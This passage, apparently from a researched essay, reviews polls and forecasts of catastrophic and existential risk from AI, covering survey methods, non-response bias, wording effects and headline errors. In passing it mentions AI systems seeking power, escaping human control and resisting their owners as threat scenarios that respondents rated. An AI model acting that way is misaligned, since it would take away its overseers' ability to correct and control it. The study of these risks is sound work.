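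Machine learning researchers gave a lower figure in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had presented work at two leading conferences, and the median respondent gave a 2 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) found machine learning researchers very opposed to working on lethal autonomous weapons, but that finding doesn't tell us what they thought the weapons might do.

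One survey of language researchers asked a question closer to the Terminator scenario, in which Skynet starts a nuclear war. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 people who took part, 36 per cent agreed. Because the question asked only whether this was plausible, someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably agree, as could someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

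Women (46 per cent) and members of under-represented minorities (53 per cent) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have less trust in people's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has disproportionately harmed women and minorities. They also think the 36 per cent figure understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI, presumably because a person can worry a lot about harm less severe than nuclear war.

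### What 2,778 researchers answered in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the most widely quoted surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 each, and 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those contacted, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full analysis by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in a journal only in October 2025, two years after the survey. Respondents gave their answers before companies sold AI agents that work for hours, and well before the break-ins of 2026.

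Nearly every respondent answered a version of Müller and Bostrom's question, but about more capable machines. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked people to assume it will exist at some point. On that assumption, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction. The mean was 9 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

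These figures apply only if such machines are ever built, a condition that is easy to forget when quoting them. If a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the machines will ever exist, and a 5 per cent chance of disaster if they do, the researcher's estimate of the overall risk from them is 3 per cent.

AI Impacts also asked most respondents one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three were about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

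| What the question covered | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control is the closest of the three to a Terminator-style scenario, because it excludes people deliberately using AI to destroy each other. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the median answer should have been lower than for the general question, but it was twice as high. Different people answered each version, and the wording probably influenced them.

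Researchers also disagreed more than a median of 5 per cent may suggest. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, with a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority with very high estimates can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. If nine researchers say 5 per cent and one says 70 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the mean is 11.5 per cent.

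Most respondents (68 per cent) thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. When the Generation Lab, a polling company, surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023, about 72 per cent felt optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 per cent felt pessimistic.

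Respondents to the AI Impacts survey judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was an even chance or better for every trait except "take actions to attain power". At least half of those who answered thought it less likely than not that even a few leading systems would seek power. Grace and colleagues call this arguably the most sinister trait on the list and note that a prominent argument for extinction risk depends on it.

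Another question listed eleven worrying scenarios, including one quite like Skynet, in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many respondents thought they deserved extreme concern, and this one came seventh. False information came first, and 86 per cent considered it a substantial or extreme concern. Dangerous groups using AI to make things such as engineered viruses worried 73 per cent, as did authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Like several people in the 2009 magazine poll, these researchers mostly worried about what other people would do with AI.

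AI Impacts summarised Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, and 54 per cent of respondents considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when asked why people worry about future risks from AI, 55 per cent said the worry was due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to think that the danger is real but that the public misunderstands it.

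AI researchers' estimates of the danger have hardly risen. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, although respondents now expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner. They gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers apparently concluded from its success that powerful AI was closer but not more dangerous.

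The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were more open to the idea of an intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel of 2009. The survey described the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct.

There was another round in 2024. Grace wrote in *FAQ* that its results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 answers are still the latest published in the series.

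Kauk also asked 241 language models the general extinction question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and 90 per cent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among the researchers. In 88 per cent of answers, the model named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The models learned from what people had written about AI risk, probably including the AI Impacts survey, so they should not be counted as 241 more experts. Nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

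### What worries AI researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had recently written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The survey included a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people typed an answer. The team read all the answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, sometimes putting one answer in two or three.

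Only 3.4 per cent of the answers, or about 126, mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. More people complained about hype (5.1 per cent) than about existential risk. One was annoyed that people regard AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", and thought they should just know roughly how it works, as they do with a washing machine.

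Another respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", as in a "SkyNet-like scenario", but about criminals, armies and greedy companies. In a longer version of the answer, given in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the respondent expected people to use far more "stupid" AI to benefit themselves at other people's expense, "very often in insipid ways".

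The 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk leaves out some people with closely related fears. The team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent). Adding these to existential risk gives 12 per cent at most, since some answers fell into more than one category. At 12 per cent, these fears together would be slightly more common than worry about malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues' own total for the misuse categories, combined in the same way, is nearly 25 per cent.

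The UCL survey and the AI Impacts survey can both be right, because a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The AI Impacts respondents themselves ranked misinformation as a greater concern than an AI with the wrong goals. The UCL figure is a fair answer to the claim that AI researchers think about little except extinction. It doesn't show how likely they consider extinction to be, because the survey didn't include that question.

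The UCL respondents were also generally positive about AI. Eighty-seven per cent said its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent said the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent in a survey of the British public. About half of the researchers considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, although the survey did not define the term. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable.

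### Researchers who study the danger

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe ("P(doom)" in slang) than other AI researchers do, and the two groups also disagree about more basic questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers disagreed strongly with the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, with an average rating of 1.57. Academics and engineers leaned slightly towards agreeing, with averages of 3.27 and 3.57.

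Of the experts surveyed, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements. They may have thought the danger was real but smaller than people claim. Only about a fifth of the experts had heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. Many who reject the Terminator story may therefore be rejecting the version in which machines act out of fear and hatred, without having considered the chess robot.

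In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. People who consider the risk tiny are unlikely to work on reducing it, so the median is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers in general think.

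The figure also covers much besides extinction. One attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and said disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans remained in their present form. Two attendees could therefore expect the same future and give opposite answers.

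Seventy-three per cent of respondents wanted the community to do more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on AI taking over by itself, though those who expected AGI soonest wanted more. This may partly be because they thought human takeover was neglected, rather than more likely. Robots came up only in connection with timing. Several respondents said they gave later estimates for AGI because the survey's definition included jobs that need a body.

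In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave high probabilities to much smaller disasters. The study asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the group thinks. The experts gave each of 18 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, only five risks had more than a 10 per cent chance, one of which was weapons and cyberattacks.

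Here, though, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. An AI-assisted cyberattack could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone, so these percentages are not comparable with estimates of the probability of extinction.

### Forecasters

Experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare experts with people who specialise in prediction. The participants included domain experts and 88 superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. They estimated a long list of risks, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded.

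The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts put the chance at 3 per cent, specialists in nuclear and biological risks at 2 per cent, and people who study existential risk in general at 4.75 per cent. The question covered only extinction, so these figures should be lower than those from surveys that also include disempowerment.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two sides were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Both sides thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was low, but it was well above the 0.074 per cent they gave nuclear war, the method Skynet used. They gave engineered diseases 0.01 per cent, whereas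 Vermeer's team at RAND ranked engineered diseases above nuclear war.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity, or over 800 million people, dies within five years. Skynet's nuclear attack would easily meet that threshold, so this question is closer to the film's scenario than one about extinction.

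Panel members gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
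|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so the overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 per cent. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

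The median expert on the panel gave a 62 per cent chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which a single AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent, and members of the public said 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure such as the power grid, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

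The superforecasters gave a higher answer here, even though their predecessors in the 2022 tournament were much less worried than the experts about extinction. They apparently expect AI to cause serious accidents but think these would fall far short of ending humanity, so a general faith in technology doesn't explain the lower concern about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members also expect AI to matter more than they did the previous summer. In the spring of 2026, the institute again asked them to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups were still fairly optimistic. Of the experts,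 57.5 per cent expected AI to be good for the United States overall over the next twenty years, as did 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public.

### What prominent researchers say themselves

Newspapers quote individual researchers more often than surveys. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both in support of a halt to the AI race. Neither man was necessarily talking about extinction, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio that December that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI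 wiping out humanity within thirty years.

More estimates followed in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of risking human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

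The estimates differ even more when converted to annual risks. Spread evenly over time, a 10 per cent risk in ten years is about 1 per cent a year, while a 70 per cent risk in three years is about 33 per cent a year. Hubinger and Williams both work at leading AI companies and presumably see similar systems, so access to the technology isn't enough to produce agreement.

Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks fears of extinction are widely exaggerated. He doubts that AI systems can keep improving themselves without people, and he worries more about how people will use them. He doesn't give a percentage, and sceptics seldom do, so a list of published estimates will tend to be too high even if everyone on it is sincere.

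### The results side by side

The medians and averages below answer different questions, so the table is not a ranking of how worried each group was.

| Sample | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 British and American computer scientists | Early 1970s | Risk of an ultimate machine "takeover" | About half of those who answered said "negligible" |
| 170 AI experts, mostly from conferences | 2012–13 | Chance of existential catastrophe, if machines match people in most professions | Mean 18% |
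| Machine learning researchers (524 took part) | 2019 | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | Median 2% |
| 327 language researchers | 2022 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
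| 2,778 AI researchers (2,704 answered) | October 2023 | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 2,637 of the same researchers, in three groups | October 2023 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, in three wordings | Medians 5%, 10% and 5% |
| 3,718 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
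| 111 AI experts | Published 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, for 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Experts on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

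## How much weight do such polls deserve?

By the Slashdot reader's count, seven of the eight people in the 2009 magazine poll gave a clear answer, and three of them said yes. That is 43 per cent, but seven answers are far too few to show what roboticists and science fiction authors in general believed. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true shares that could easily have produced this result, runs from about 10 to 82 per cent. If only one person in ten in the wider group believed in a robot uprising, a random sample of seven would still include three or more believers about once in forty tries.

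Even that wide range assumes that the magazine picked names at random, but editors look for people who are well known, likely to reply and interesting to read. Polling 700 people chosen in the same way would narrow the interval to about four points either side, but it would still estimate only the opinions of people whom editors like to quote.

The Slashdot reader's theory was that people who work with real machines say yes and authors say no. In the discussion destinyland started, the reader sorted four of the seven voters under AI research and three under science fiction. All three yeses came from the researchers. If a person's job made no difference, luck alone would produce this pattern about 11 per cent of the time, since only 4 of the 35 ways to choose three people out of seven consist entirely of researchers. If J. Storrs Hall counts as a technologist, which fits Futurismic better,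 the figure is 10 in 35, or 29 per cent. The reader also grouped the voters after seeing their votes, which makes a pattern easier to find.

Seven votes can't refute the theory either, so it could still be true. But if the pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. People who build AI may understand the danger better, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to build it.

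### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts got nearly 400 times as many answers to its main question in 2023, so its sampling error is small. If the respondents were a random sample, the share who see at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome would lie between about 36 and 40 per cent.

The respondents decided for themselves whether to reply, so they were not a random sample. Grace and colleagues invited people at 18,459 working email addresses, and 15 per cent replied. About 6 per cent of everyone invited (38 per cent of 15 per cent) are therefore known to have given at least a 10 per cent chance. The true share could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the others would have done so, to 91 per cent, if all of them would have. More respondents would narrow this range only if they made up a larger share of the people invited.

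Nobody believes either extreme, but smaller differences between people who replied and people who didn't would matter too. The true share would be half the published one if about 16 per cent of those who didn't reply held that view, compared with 38 per cent of those who did. The 5 per cent median is more sensitive to such differences. It depends on at least half of people giving 5 per cent or more, and 58 per cent of respondents did. If fewer than about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5 per cent.

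Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, so Grace and colleagues looked for measurable differences in public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61 per cent as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66 per cent as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply.

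These gaps don't suggest that the survey exaggerated the danger. Respondents in industry and in universities both gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent, so more replies from Asia might have raised the result. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes of either kind, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. This check is limited because researchers' web pages list their employers and papers but rarely their opinions about extinction.

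Non-response is a bigger problem for the University College London survey, in which 3.4 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Grace puts its response rate at 4 per cent, so the true share of researchers with that worry could in principle be anywhere from about 0.1 to 96 per cent. If low response is a reason to dismiss the AI Impacts result, it is at least as good a reason to be wary of this one.

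### Dietterich's refusal and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the AI Impacts survey questions and chose not to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher expects. He thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that many respondents analyzed the risks carefully before giving a number, which the survey did not require them to defend.

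Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions gave no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her with requests for extra work. She suspected that most respondents were junior people with less email to answer. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the leading AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed to money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risk from AI as a priority.

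Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, published a detailed reply in October 2025. Most of it concerns the suspicion that worried people were keener to take part:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people can have stormed out on seeing the word "extinction".
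- Only about 10 per cent said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- Among people who had given those effects little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for everyone.

The last point is the most convincing. Someone who barely remembers thinking about a subject is unlikely to have joined a survey to warn about it. If activists had produced the 5 per cent median, removing them should have lowered it, but the median did not fall.

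This doesn't deal so well with people like Dietterich, who stayed away because they disliked the questions. Grace thinks there were few of them. To get some idea of how much they could matter, suppose the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing were all sceptics who would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The share giving at least 10 per cent would then fall from 38 to about 32 per cent, and the median would drop to just below 5 per cent. That is a harsh assumption, since many probably left because they were busy, and Grace points out that they could see only three pages, only the last of which mentioned extinction.

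Mitchell's guess about junior people was partly right. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about 69 per cent as likely as average to reply. But 59 per cent of those who replied gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, slightly more than among all respondents. Years of experience in the field made more difference than citations. Of the people who had worked in their current field for 20 years or more, 48 per cent put the chance at 5 per cent or higher, so that group's median was a little lower than the one in the headlines.

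Dietterich is right that a question beginning with an assumption can mislead people who quote the answer without the assumption. However, the three questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment contained no instruction to assume that such machines would exist, and their medians were no lower. His complaint about risk analysis is harder to answer. People who had hardly thought about the subject also said 5 per cent, which shows that activists did not create the figure but also gives reason to doubt how much thought went into it. Respondents may simply have chosen 5 per cent as a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

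Grace argues that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the survey shows this is false. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, but she points out that governments rely on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. Dietterich would prefer governments to fund research into each risk. The two positions are compatible, because a survey can show what researchers think without showing whether they are right.

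### A difference of 69 years

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts, which asked its respondents nearly the same question in two ways. It asked some when machines would outdo people at every *task* and others when machines would do so at every *occupation*. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the answers should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations.

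Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering, respondents who got the second question had considered lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to think of one of the last jobs a machine would take over. Thinking about particular people at work may make full automation seem more distant. Also, only respondents who got the first question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

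The forecasts also depended on how the question was phrased. AI Impacts gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years that AI could do all tasks, and the second group's implied the same chance in 34 years. That gap is larger than the shift after ChatGPT came out, when the forecast moved 13 years closer.

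Averaging poll answers doesn't remove errors caused by a question's wording. Guesses that are too high and too low partly cancel out, but wording can push everyone's answers the same way.

The most extreme example comes from an experiment with American college graduates, run by the researchers behind the 2022 forecasting tournament. They gave some participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". These participants gave answers nearly a million times lower than those of people who typed a percentage. Grace suggests that AI researchers would be less easily swayed because they have more mathematical training. She also argues that a person who believes the risk is one in a million would type 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That seems right, but nobody has published the same experiment with AI researchers,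 and it would be cheap to run.

The AI Impacts and University College London results don't contradict each other, because asking for a probability is very different from asking for the greatest worry. Rankings of "concern" are also hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether respondents call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

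A poll that mentions the film, or seems to, is also harder to interpret. According to the Pew Research Center (2006), many of the internet experts who judged its scenario about uncontrollable technology compared it with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Frankenstein*, whether they agreed with it or not. Some were judging a plot they remembered, while others were reading the scenario word by word. The poll that International Business Times reported began by reminding people of films in which robots kill, which made them more likely to judge a remembered plot.

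The answers a poll offers can also distort its result. In the comments on KDnuggets' *Will Artificial Intelligence be a threat to Humanity?* (2015), a reader named Mike leaned towards thinking that AI was a threat and that this was good, because he valued intelligence more than flesh. The poll had no such option, so he voted "no" to avoid supporting people who thought the threat was bad. The site's editor also said he had caught bots voting in previous polls.

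### From the questionnaire to the headline

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 36 per cent thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. In its headline, Best Life turned this into 36 per cent of scientists being afraid that robots might bring about "Judgment Day" in the near future.

Almost every part of the headline differs from the question. The question did not mention robots, and it asked about "this century", not the near future. It also asked whether a disaster was plausible, and a person can think so without being afraid of it. The scientists all specialised in language software and made up only about 5 per cent of the group the survey was meant to represent. In the same article, Julian Michael, who led the survey, says that some respondents probably had rogue AI in mind but others were thinking of "more classic geopolitical disasters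 with AI splashed in", such as a mistake in a nuclear warning system.

The AI Impacts median is also easy to misreport. It means that at least half of the respondents put the probability at 5 per cent or higher, not that 5 per cent of researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity, which would make the other 95 per cent sound unconcerned. Headlines that mention only extinction leave out disempowerment, which the question also covered. Grace suspects that many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind.

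Headlines can also err toward reassurance. *Scientific American* ran the headline "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" above an article in which critics worry that the survey *may* be biased. Nobody could establish that the survey exaggerates the risk without knowing how large the risk is.

Pollsters sometimes misread their own results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated the figure. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would pick "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened, not the probability of rapid progress.

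The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that most of the panel will. One expert might be certain that progress will be a borderline case, which 23 per cent of the panel will call rapid. Another might see a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report, but the correction is unlikely to reach everyone who read the original number.

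### Forecasts that have come due

A good questionnaire and an accurate headline are not much use if experts can't predict AI in the first place. Some evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which included 172 questions on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with events, including four measures of AI progress:

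| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a test of competition maths | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

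Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated its progress more. That gives little reason to trust the experts' higher estimate of the extinction risk from AI, because the same rapid improvement in language models affected all four results, so they are hardly separate tests. Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

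Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology too. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

The tournament participants did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a single person's forecast, which is a good reason to prefer a survey median to the opinion of one famous researcher. But even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

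The Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, are a harder test. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem of this kind without human help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most confident quarter of the experts said 81 per cent and the least confident quarter 30 per cent. For 2030, the median was about 20 per cent among both experts and superforecasters.

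It took about a year. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

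Hardly anyone expected the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even shortly before it was announced. In August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related question. Even after OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems in October, the proof came as a huge surprise, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date was in the 2040s in July and 2035 just before the proof was announced. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

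A 20 per cent forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, since one in five such events should. A forecaster can also score well without understanding the world well, because of how a question is judged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave AI only a 2 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027. The panel would count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute did, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, but the institute can't accept either solution before late 2028, so Mayland's forecast will almost certainly be scored as right.

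### Why a good record may not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with testable results, including designing better AI. If he is right, forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may also underestimate its progress toward the abilities a dangerous machine would need. But a computer can't check a plan for running a mine or deceiving a government for years the way it can check a proof, so a surprise in mathematics is weaker evidence about those abilities.

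The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy was directly linked to opinions about extinction. It divided the tournament participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known answers and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

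One reason may be that forecasting habits that work well over three years are poor preparation for an unprecedented event. A person who always predicts that nothing will change will have an excellent record until something does. Forecasting AI's progress is also only part of the problem. A person could predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge whether a machine would try to resist its owners, or whether people would notice in time.

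The other difficulty is that extinction forecasts are almost impossible to check against events. Nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and years of survival do little to separate high forecasts from low ones. The tournament's AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, those forecasts imply a 99.6 per cent and a 99.95 per cent chance, respectively, of surviving any ten years. Ten years without extinction would therefore give hardly any reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

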